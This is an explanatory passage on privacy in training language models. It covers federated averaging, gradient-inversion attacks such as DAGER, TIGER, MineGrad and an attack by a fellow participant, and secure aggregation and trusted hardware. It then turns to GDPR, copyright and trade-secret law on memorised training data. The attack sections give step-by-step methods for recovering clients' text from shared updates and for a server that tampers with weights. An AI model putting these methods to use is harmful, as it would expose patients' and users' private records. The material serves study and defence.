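DP-SGD reduces what the model learns during training, but the supplier can then answer any number of questions or publish the weights. PAC-private generation keeps the model's knowledge intact, but the supplier must keep all versions of the model secret, run many of them for each answer and stop answering when the privacy budget runs out. Its limit on leakage is also an average over the random halves of this particular archive, whereas differential privacy holds for every possible dataset. PAC-private generation therefore suits a service that answers few questions for known users, such as a hospital's researchers, better than a public chatbot.

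## Federated training and what shared updates reveal

DP-SGD assumes that whoever runs the training already holds all the records. Three hospitals with a few thousand discharge notes each would get a better model by training together, especially if they train with differential privacy, but the law or their promises to patients may stop them from pooling the notes. Federated training lets each hospital keep its notes and share only the changes that training makes to its copy of the model. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google published the standard method, federated averaging, in 2017.

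### One round with three hospitals

A coordinating server holds the current model, and one round of training goes as follows:

1. The server sends the model to all three hospitals.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own notes, for one step or for several passes.
3. Each hospital sends back its update, which is the difference between its weights after and before training.
4. The server averages the updates, counting each hospital in proportion to its number of notes, adds the average to the old weights and sends out the new model.

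The table follows a single weight through one round.

| Hospital | Notes | Update | Share of all notes | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | −0.04 | 50% | −0.020 |
| B | 3,000 | +0.02 | 30% | +0.006 |
| C | 2,000 | −0.10 | 20% | −0.020 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 100% | −0.034 |

If the weight was 0.500 before the round, it is 0.466 afterwards. A full run repeats this for every weight, often over hundreds of rounds.

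Federated training changes who sees the hospitals' notes, but it doesn't prevent the finished model from memorizing them. If each hospital takes a single gradient step per round on all its notes, the weighted average of those steps is the same step they would have taken on the pooled notes. The finished model then has the same weights as one trained on the pool, so an attacker can extract the same records from it. With several local steps per round, the weights differ slightly but still depend on the same notes.

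The notes are not fully hidden during training either, because each hospital computes its update from them. The server sees every hospital's update, and each hospital sees the average. Hospital C can subtract its own contribution of −0.020 from the average of −0.034 and learn that A and B together contributed −0.014. With only two hospitals, each could work out the other's exact update.

### How a gradient gives away its text

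Reconstructing training data from gradients or updates is called gradient inversion. In 2019, Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han did this by starting from random data and adjusting it until its gradient matched the one a participant had sent. The method worked well for images, which an attacker can change by tiny amounts, but text is harder because words can't be adjusted gradually.

Later attacks on text use a property of the linear layers in a language model. Such a layer takes a list of numbers, or vector, for each token and multiplies it by a matrix of weights W. Put the input vectors of a batch into a matrix Z, with one row per token. Then

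gradient for W = Zᵀ × S

where Zᵀ is Z with its rows turned into columns, and S records how the loss would change with each of the layer's outputs. Every column of the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the layer's input vectors.

Suppose a batch has two tokens with the vectors (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), and the server receives a gradient with the columns (0.5, 2, 3) and (−1, 1, −1). In both columns, the third number equals twice the first plus the second, as it does in every weighted sum of the two token vectors. The server can work out this rule from the columns alone and then test every token in the vocabulary. A token with the vector (1, 0, 2) passes, but one with the vector (1, 2, 1) fails because its third number would have to be 4.

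DAGER, which Ivo Petrov and colleagues published in 2024, applies this test to real models. It first looks for tokens that fit the gradient of the first attention layer. At the second layer, each vector also depends on the tokens before it, so DAGER can test the beginnings of sentences and extend them one token at a time.

The test works only if the batch has fewer tokens than the model's hidden dimension, which is the number of entries in each vector. In the example, a third token would normally add a third independent direction, so the columns could span the whole three-dimensional space and every token in the vocabulary would pass. GPT-J has a hidden dimension of 4,096, so a batch of eight 500-token notes is just under the limit, and a ninth note puts it over.

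In *FEDSPY-LLM*, Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026) measured the decline using GPT-2 on clinical notes from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. Their own attack returns to matching gradients, but also penalises token vectors that fail the test and then works out the order of the tokens. The table gives ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap between the recovered and real words, in any order, on a scale from 0 to 100.

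| Notes in the batch | DAGER | FedSpy-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 71.2 | 77.0 |
| 32 | 41.2 | 53.6 |
| 64 | 1.9 | 18.4 |
| 128 | 0.0 | 20.2 |

Large batches of long records were therefore a fairly good defence against this kind of attack. They became a weaker one in 2026.

### TIGER and noisy gradients

Adding a little random noise to the gradient also defeats DAGER, because every true token then breaks the rule slightly and DAGER rejects it. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance. The attack starts from 500 random vectors for each token and adjusts each vector step by step to fit the gradients of the first 15 layers as closely as possible. It then picks the vocabulary token nearest to the best result.

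The attack was tested on Google's Gemma 3 model with four billion weights, using 16-token Wikipedia passages. The attacker is a server that follows the training protocol but studies what it receives, and it knows the number of passages and their lengths. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for different standard deviations of the noise on each number in the gradient.

| Passages in the batch | No noise | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
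|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

DAGER scored between 85.8 and 93.7 without noise and zero in every test with noise. Rounding the gradients to 16 bits also reduced DAGER's score to zero, but only lowered TIGER's from 99.1 to 94.5.

According to the TIGER paper's summary, the attack recovers more than 70% at the highest noise level, but this is true only for a single passage. With eight passages the score is 19.4, and some of that may come from common words such as "the" that any guess would contain. In the paper's tests on a different model, an older attack scored about 23 on 16 passages with or without noise, which suggests that scores in this range can reflect little real information about the text.

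Kalikman and colleagues describe their setting as defended by differential privacy, but they state neither an ε nor a clipping length. Noise without clipping gives no finite ε, because nothing limits how much one record can change the gradient. If the client clipped its gradient to a length of 1, a common choice, sharing one gradient from a single passage at the highest noise level they tested would have an ε of about 500,000 (with a δ of 0.00001). With eight passages, each clipped to the same length before averaging, ε would still be about 8,300. An ε of 8 for one passage would take noise of about 0.6, which is 600 times the highest level they tested.

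Properly private training can use noise of 0.001, but only with large batches. If 600 records share a batch, noise of 0.6 on their total becomes 0.001 on their average, and each record's share of the average shrinks by the same factor. TIGER's batches had at most eight passages, so each passage contributed far more to the average. TIGER used noise levels chosen because they did not harm the model. In its training test, accuracy hardly fell until the noise exceeded 0.01, ten times the highest level used in the attack. The experiments show that nominal amounts of noise are no defence, but they do not test the protection that a meaningful ε would give.

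### Updates from LoRA and other adapters

Hospitals that fine-tune with LoRA send only the gradients of the thin added matrices, which reveal less to an attacker. If the rank is 8, the columns of the gradient span at most eight dimensions, however many tokens the batch has. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) point out in *MineGrad* that DAGER then works only if the batch has no more tokens than the rank, which is typically between 1 and 64, a limit that a single sentence can exceed.

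Meerza and colleagues tested their attack on batches of four short English sentences. They compared full fine-tuning with SLoRA, a version of LoRA for federated training, and FedAdapter, which inserts small trainable layers into the model. Each cell gives ROUGE-1, then ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of neighbouring words and so also reflects word order.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | SLoRA | FedAdapter |
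|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.6 / 90.1 | 72.5 / 42.1 | 49.6 / 31.2 |
| GPT-2 | 94.3 / 91.2 | 61.9 / 40.3 | 45.7 / 33.3 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 96.6 / 93.1 | 55.7 / 36.3 | 41.1 / 30.0 |

The smaller updates hide much of the word order but still expose many of the words, and in a patient's note a single word, such as the name of a drug, can be the sensitive information. Meerza and colleagues assume that the server sees each participant's gradient separately.

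Even small shared updates can reveal training data. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on models that contain adapters, which are inserted layers that compress each vector into fewer numbers and expand it again. One adapter sits directly after the model's word table, so its gradient shows which tokens the client used. A second adapter's gradient helps assemble those tokens into sentences. The attack scored above 99 on both ROUGE measures with batches of up to 128 texts. It does not carry over directly to LoRA, which has no such layer after the word table.

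A dishonest server can also alter the model to recover training text from the updates. In MineGrad, Sami and colleagues have the server modify the base model and the LoRA matrices before sending them out, so that each column of one matrix's gradient is almost exactly the vector of a single token. With a rank of 4, the server can recover four tokens from each layer, so four layers are enough to recover all 16 tokens of a short text. The attack recovered such texts almost perfectly from three of the four models tested. In batches of 64 texts, it still recovered between 41.6% and 52.2% of the tokens, depending on the dataset.

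The tampering ruins the model, but the server needs only one round, and the researchers argue that participants rarely watch the training closely. Three hospitals could notice the tampering more easily than phone users, because they can test the model they receive on a few held-out notes before training it. They can also block this version of the attack by downloading the base model from its developer instead of from the server.

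### An attack by a fellow participant

All these attackers are servers that see a participant's update. Many people have assumed that averaging the updates of many participants would protect the individual texts. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) weakened this assumption with an attack that generates many candidate sentences, computes the gradient each would cause, and looks for the few whose gradients add up to the observed one. The attack still recovered meaningful text when 128 texts were mixed, though with many errors.

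In November 2026 came an attack that another participant could carry out. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, assume a participant who follows the rules and sees only what the server sends to everyone. Dividing the change in the model's weights by the step size gives the average gradient. The attacker then removes their own part of it:

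others' average gradient = (c × average gradient − own gradient) / (c − 1)

where c is the number of participants. The rest of the attack works on this remainder:

1. The attacker lists the tokens that the others used. In models with separate tables for reading and writing words, training changes a row of the reading table only if its token occurred in the input. In one test, this step found 866 of 921 tokens and no false ones.
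2. The attacker builds candidate sentences from these tokens. A score favours tokens whose row in the writing table changed in the direction expected after the sentence so far, and also favours natural-sounding text.
3. The attacker computes each candidate's own gradient and checks whether it is present in the remainder at the same strength for several of its tokens. A wrong sentence will usually fail this check.
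4. The attacker subtracts the gradients of all confirmed sentences from the remainder, which makes the other sentences easier to find, and starts again from the first step.

The subtraction matters a great deal. With 128 film-review sentences from four participants, the first pass recovered 51 sentences exactly. Seven more passes recovered another 49, for a total of 100 (78.1%) with no false recoveries. The batch had 2,048 tokens, about 2.7 times the model's hidden dimension of 768. The limit that stopped DAGER does not apply here because the attack reads a part of the model that is usually four times as wide as the hidden dimension, and the number of distinct tokens matters there, rather than the total.

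The main reported result is that the attack exactly recovers up to 80.2% of other participants' sentences from averages over up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. The 80.2% figure probably applies near the top of that token range, because the attack recovered 123 of 128 sentences (96%) from the Enron emails in the 2,048-token test. Recovery fell to about 40% with 512 short sentences and towards zero with the largest batches.

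Most hospital projects would differ from the experiment in ways that make the attack harder:

- Participants retrain all the model's weights. The researchers did not test LoRA, which leaves the word tables and the other parts the attack reads unchanged.
- Each participant sends one raw gradient per round. The researchers also report the same recovery across 20 combinations of local steps and step sizes, so a few small steps are no obstacle. Long local training moves the weights further from the point where the attacker computes gradients, which should make the match worse.
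- The full attack works on models such as Pythia and GPT-J, in which two parts of each layer read the same input side by side. In most current models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the second part reads the output of the first. A reduced version of the attack recovered 38 sentences from GPT-2 across all its tests, but a third of the sentences it accepted were wrong. On Mistral's seven-billion-weight model, it recovered seven of 32.
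- The texts are short. With 32 email texts, the attack recovered all of them at lengths of up to 48 tokens, but far fewer at 96 tokens, where a third of its answers were wrong. A discharge note can have many hundreds of tokens.

How the server applies the average also matters. When it used FedAdam, which rescales the change to each weight, the attack recovered nothing, although the researchers warn that an attacker could adapt.

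Clipping the gradients did not help, because it multiplies a whole gradient by one number, which the attack estimates anyway. Every amount of noise tested stopped the attack completely, but this is limited evidence that noise protects the text. In Kalikman and colleagues' tests, DAGER also failed at the smallest amount of noise, and TIGER then recovered most of the text from the same gradients.

### Secure aggregation

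The server needs only the total of the updates, so the hospitals can hide the individual ones. In secure aggregation, which Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published in 2017, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number. One hospital adds it to its contribution and the other subtracts it. In the next table, A and B share 5.1, A and C share −2.3, and B and C share 0.7.

| Hospital | True contribution | Random numbers added | What the server receives |
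|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.020 | +5.1 − 2.3 | 2.780 |
| B | +0.006 | −5.1 + 0.7 | −4.394 |
| C | −0.020 | +2.3 − 0.7 | 1.580 |
| Total | −0.034 | 0 | −0.034 |

The random numbers that mask each hospital's update cancel in the total, so the server gets the right average without learning what any hospital contributed. Real systems do this with whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so that a masked value looks completely random. These systems also let the remaining participants cancel the masks of one that drops out partway through.

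With secure aggregation, an honest server can no longer run TIGER or FedSpy-LLM on one hospital's gradient, because it has only the combined gradient, which contains more tokens and is harder to invert. Secure aggregation does not stop Shrikanth and colleagues' attacker, who uses only the average. But it does hide which hospital a recovered sentence came from, unless the sentence identifies the hospital, for example by naming a ward or a doctor.

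A dishonest server can also get around secure aggregation by sending different participants different models, as Dario Pasquini and colleagues showed in 2022. It might give A and B a version in which the part it wants to read always produces a zero gradient, so that the total for that part is C's gradient alone. The hospitals can prevent this by comparing checksums of the model before they train. With only three participants, two could also plausibly collude, which would completely expose the third's update.

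### Where to add the noise

Differentially private noise limits what the shared updates and the finished model reveal. The strength of this protection depends on the unit of privacy and on who adds the noise.

One option is to clip each participant's whole update and add noise to the total, so that the guarantee covers everything one participant contributed. This works with thousands of phones but not with a few hospitals. For the earlier LoRA adapter, with a noise multiplier of 1, the noise on the total is typically 256 times as long as the clipping length C. Averaging over 10,000 phones reduces the noise to about 0.03 × C, which is small beside an average update that can be up to C long. With three hospitals it is still about 85 × C, and the model would learn nothing.

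Hospitals would do better to run DP-SGD on their own notes with the patient as the unit of privacy. If the server sees each hospital's update separately, each hospital has to add the full amount of noise itself, and the combined update has about 1.7 times the necessary noise.

Secure aggregation reduces the noise each hospital needs to add. If everyone sees only the total, each of three hospitals can add 58% of the full amount, because their independent noise combines to 100%. But a curious hospital can subtract its own noise, which leaves 82%. If each adds 71% instead, the other two still provide the full amount after that subtraction. The guarantee now depends on every hospital adding its share, and the others cannot see whether it does.

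### Google's keyboard and verifiable servers

Google has used federated training for years in Gboard, its phone keyboard, which predicts the next word as people type. Phones train the model on their users' typing while idle and charging, then send updates to Google's servers. In 2022 Google announced a Spanish-language model with a formal privacy guarantee (ε = 8.9, δ = 10⁻¹⁰) covering everything a phone contributed. If the guarantee had the bell-curve form that Gomez and colleagues recommend reporting, an attacker with a false positive rate of 1% could identify at most about 15% of the participating phones, although the ε alone would allow nearly all of them to be identified.

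By early 2024, Google reported more than 30 keyboard models with such guarantees in over seven languages. Their ε ranged from 0.994 to 13.69, at the same δ. The lowest value limits the same measure to about 1.5%, barely better than guessing. Users of the same app therefore get very different protection depending on their language and country, partly because some languages have more phones available for training.

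For most of these models, Google's server clips the updates and adds the noise, so users have to trust that the server runs the code Google describes and doesn't store the updates before adding the noise. Secure aggregation would hide the individual updates, but it is slow and hard to combine with large models.

Trusted hardware offers a way to check the server. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner cannot read. In a process called attestation, the processor also signs a statement containing a fingerprint of the program, so a remote device can verify exactly which code is running.

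In 2024, Google researchers described a system called confidential federated computations, which processes data from phones in sealed memory. Each phone encrypts its data before uploading it. A key service, also running in sealed memory, releases the decryption key only to programs whose fingerprints the phone has approved. The code is open and the fingerprints go into a public log, so outsiders can check that an approved program adds the promised noise and releases nothing else. In 2025, Google described using the system to find common words missing from Gboard's dictionary.

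Federated training was meant to keep raw data on the phone, but in this arrangement the data leave it in encrypted form. In return, the server does the heavy computing, and users have evidence that noise is added instead of having to take it on trust. Three hospitals could use the same approach. Each would check the fingerprint of the training program before uploading its notes, and none would have to trust the others to add noise.

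The protection depends on both the hardware and the approved code. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that reads secrets from the sealed memory of Intel and AMD server processors through a cheap device attached to the memory connections. In some cases it also recovered the keys that sign the attestation, which would let an attacker fake the evidence. The attack needs physical access to the machine, so a cloud provider's staff could carry it out but a remote hacker could not. If the hospitals approve a program that trains without noise, the finished model can still memorise their notes, even though the sealed memory hides those notes from the server.

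## Legal duties when a model can reveal its training data

After joint training, each of the three hospitals holds its own discharge notes and a model that may reproduce some of them. Data protection law clearly covers the notes. Most of the hospitals' remaining duties depend on whether it also covers the model.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a model's weights contain such information, the organisation in charge (the "controller") needs a legal basis for keeping, copying or sharing them, and the people in the training data have rights over them. If the weights contain none, a company could store them or give them to a subsidiary as freely as any other software, but the GDPR would still cover the training itself and any personal data that users type in or the model outputs.

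### The European test for an anonymous model

In September 2024, Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The national regulators had no common position at the time. In *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), issued that December, the EDPB said that regulators should judge each model separately and that a model trained on personal data is not anonymous by default.

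A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in its training data, the likelihood that someone extracts that person's data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that a query reveals it, intentionally or not. Regulators should consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time, the available technology and any extra information needed.

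In the EDPB's view, personal information encoded in a model's weights can remain personal data if someone can extract it. The EDPB says this is always the case for a model built to reveal data about particular people in its training set, such as one that imitates a person's voice.

Regulators may demand more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only employees can use. But they should also consider direct access to the weights and the chance that the model leaks, so the electricity supplier could not rely on its chatbot's output filter alone.

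### The argument that weights contain no personal data

Hamburg's data protection commissioner had taken the opposite view in a July 2024 discussion paper, arguing that a language model stores only fragments of words and numerical relationships between them, none of which relates to an identifiable person. Storing a model would then not count as processing personal data, and people could demand access or erasure only for a system's inputs and outputs. OpenAI made a similar argument to a German court, saying that its models reflect statistical patterns and do not store specific texts, according to Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*.

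Hamburg's position has practical strengths. Models memorise only a minority of their training data, and many attacks need thousands of queries or the exact opening of a record. Under EU case law, a way of identifying people does not count if it takes disproportionate effort. If all weights counted as personal data, anyone who downloaded an open model would owe duties to millions of people they could not find in it.

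The argument for the EDPB's position is that the legal definition of personal data depends on what someone can find out, not on how a file stores it. Like model weights, a compressed file contains no readable names until software decodes it. If a chatbot given a customer's name produces her random nine-digit account number, and a model trained without her chat does not, the number came from the chatbot's weights.

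The evidence on memorisation supports the EDPB's case-by-case approach. Hamburg's general claim is wrong for memorised records, though it may well be right for most people who appear once in a huge web collection. A supplier that has fine-tuned a model on 5,000 chats should assume that the model contains personal data until tests show otherwise.

### The GDPR in late 2026

A change to the definition of personal data could have altered this answer. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) outlines the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to cut companies' compliance costs. Under the Commission's draft, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. Suppose a software vendor received an adapter that had memorised account numbers but no names,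 and only the supplier could look up whose numbers they were. The file would then have been personal data only for the supplier.

The member states' governments did not accept this. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the negotiating position the Council of the EU agreed on 21 October 2026 keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymised data. That does not fully settle the vendor's case, because the EU's Court of Justice had already held in *EDPS v SRB*, in September 2025, that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot reverse the pseudonyms.

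The Council agreed to make AI training on personal data easier. The privacy group noyb objected in *AI* (2026) that this creates "massive loopholes". The Council still has to agree on a final text with the European Parliament, and until then the current definition applies.

### Attack results as evidence

The controller must show that its model is anonymous. If a regulator cannot confirm this from the controller's documents, it can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability rule without extracting any records from the model. The EDPB suggests that the documents cover the measures taken during training, the attacks tested, who ran the tests and the results. The next table shows what the main kinds of evidence could contribute.

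| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction attempts on training records, compared with held-out records | How many records the model reproduces | Records that a better search would recover |
| Success of a strong membership attack at a low false positive rate | How many people an attacker could confidently place in the data | What a stronger attack would find |
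| Exposure of planted canaries | How well the model hides random secrets, such as passwords | Routes, habits and other records that are not random |
| Differential privacy with the person as the unit | A limit on every attack, including future ones | Mistakes in the code, and what other people's records reveal about the person |
| Little overfitting | Fewer leaks in some image classifiers | Memorised strings, which barely change the average loss |

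The EDPB also lists both measures against overfitting and the ratio of training data to weights. These are weak evidence that a language model will not reveal its training data, as the canary experiments showed.

The EDPB warns that a failed attack is evidence only that the model resists that attack. Testing a sample of the training data can also miss people at risk, and the two legal tests apply to every person, not to the average one. If 28 of the supplier's 5,000 chats were extractable and an auditor tested a random 500, the audit would miss all 28 about one time in twenty. With an archive this small, the auditor can test every chat.

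Test results also go out of date. For example, the TIGER attack worked despite noise that had stopped the DAGER attack. Regulators have to take technological developments into account, so a company should repeat its tests. If a model fails a later test, the company can withdraw it from its own servers but cannot recall published weights.

Someone who wants to prove that a model was trained on their data has a harder task. Jie Zhang and colleagues argue in a 2024 paper, cited by the EDPB, that membership inference attacks cannot prove it, because an outsider cannot measure the false positive rate without retraining the commercial model. A long or random passage from the person's data that appears in the model's output is much better evidence.

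### Erasure and access

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their personal data erased on certain grounds, for example if they withdraw the consent on which the processing relied. If the supplier's model is anonymous, the supplier can erase the chemotherapy customer's data by deleting her transcript and its copies. Otherwise, the supplier also has to deal with any of her data in the model's weights.

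Controllers normally have one month to tell people what they have done about a request, so retraining a LoRA adapter every month without the deleted chats could just about meet the deadline. Approximate unlearning is harder to defend, since researchers have recovered details that it was supposed to remove. Article 19 also requires the supplier to tell everyone who received her data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the supplier gave a subsidiary a copy of an adapter that memorised her chat, it would have to tell the subsidiary about the erasure.

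The right of access in Article 15 entitles her to know whether the supplier processes her data and to receive a copy. The supplier can easily give her the transcript and tell her that it used the chat for training. It cannot read her data directly from the model's weights, but it could prompt the model with her name, as an attacker would, and report the output. Any wrong details in that output might be invented, or might come from someone else's record, in which case the supplier must not pass them on to her.

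In April 2023, Italy's data protection authority told OpenAI to let people correct false information about them in ChatGPT, or have it erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI replied that it could not yet correct such errors and offered erasure. The US Federal Trade Commission had gone further in 2021, when it required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The FTC based the order on how the company had treated its users and did not have to show that a photo could be recovered from a model.

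European regulators can also fine a developer for unlawful training, or order it to erase the training data or, in serious cases, the model itself. A company that uses another developer's model should check that the developer did not train it unlawfully, for instance by looking for findings by courts or regulators. But if the developer trained the model unlawfully and then made it truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the earlier breach should not affect later use. A developer with a doubtful dataset therefore benefits from proving anonymity, which gives regulators a reason to examine that proof closely.

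### Song lyrics in the weights

A similar question has come up in copyright law. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs that its models reproduced in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA. The court held that memorised lyrics are copies both in the model and in its output (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). It also found that the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining covers preparing the training data but not training the model.

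The Munich court compared the lyrics in the training data with the outputs and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex, according to PwC's *LG München*. The model held the lyrics only as probabilities, but this still counted as copying because EU copyright law covers copies in any form. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

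OpenAI's appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when the same court ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno. Under the published judgment, LG München I (2026), Suno faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that this time the court likened the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still contains the work. The Suno judgment isn't final either.

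Legal scholars are divided over the Munich court's OpenAI ruling. Förster (2026) notes that some agree with the court's view of the weights. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court mistook a by-product of training for copying and undermined the data-mining exception. A week before the ruling, England's High Court had decided in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy. But the evidence differed, since the English judge proceeded on the basis that the model did not store any of Getty's pictures, whereas the Munich court had seen the lyrics in the model's output.

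The EU's Court of Justice may not settle the matter soon. In its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher complains about the Gemini chatbot. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), the Court's adviser recommended on 3 November that the Court decline to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. He discussed those questions anyway, but cautioned that some of his views were provisional.

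The Munich court's reasoning applies to personal data in one respect, which is that information can be present in a model even when it exists only as probabilities. The EDPB takes the same position. But copyright protects original expression, so it doesn't cover a date of birth or a meter reading. The court's method of proof is also harder to apply to personal data, because a model can guess a short detail such as a date by chance. The OpenAI case included a claim about the authors' personality rights, but it concerned altered lyrics attributed to them, and the court dismissed it, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

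A company that found its source code or manuals in another firm's model could rely on the same argument as in the ruling, because such documents usually qualify for copyright. Packet captures and voltage readings would rarely qualify.

### Trade secrets, health records and meter readings

Confidentiality rules protect some of the records that copyright and data protection law leave out. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and whose holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that trains a public chatbot on chats revealing its maximum discounts may struggle to show that it took such steps. The directive also allows people to learn secrets by testing a publicly available product. A competitor who extracted the discounts by questioning the chatbot could argue that this was lawful, although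 it is unclear how a court would treat extraction from a model. An irrevocable promise that a provider will not store prompts, of the kind Palantir wanted, is therefore useful as evidence of reasonable steps as well as a safeguard.

The Privacy Rule of the US health law HIPAA gives hospitals two ways to de-identify patient records. They can remove 18 types of identifier, provided they do not actually know that the remaining information could identify someone, or they can have a qualified expert determine and document that the risk of identification is very small. The first method suits notes, since software can search them for names and dates, but nobody can search a model's weights this way. A hospital that wants to release a model trained on identifiable notes would do better to use the second method, supported by extraction tests and a differential privacy guarantee for each patient.

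California's rules for smart meters, which its Public Utilities Commission adopted in 2011, depend on what the utility does with the data. Westrich (2025) explains in *Privacy-Preserving Analytics for Smart Meter (AMI) Data* that utilities may use customers' readings freely for primary purposes such as billing and running the grid. For secondary purposes such as marketing, they need the customer's consent or data from which nobody could reasonably identify or re-identify the customer. A model that forecasts load for the utility's own grid would probably count as a primary use. Artificial readings generated for a marketing firm would be a secondary use, so the utility would have to show that they do not expose real households.

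Separate releases can fail this standard when combined. If a utility publishes electricity use by postcode and a list of homes in a solar programme, a postcode with only one such home may expose that household.

Westrich recommends differential privacy for statistics that leave the utility and estimates that, at an ε of up to 1, the noise changes hourly totals for a feeder, the line that supplies a neighbourhood, by less than 1%. This is plausible for a single hour. If 1,000 homes together use 1,000 kilowatt-hours in an hour and no home uses more than 5, an ε of 1 adds noise of about 5 kilowatt-hours, or 0.5%. But each household contributes to all 24 hourly totals in a day. In the simplest accounting, releasing each total with an ε of 1 gives an ε of 24 for the day, far too high for a meaningful guarantee. Keeping the whole day's ε at 1 would require 24 times as much noise in each total,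 or about 12%.
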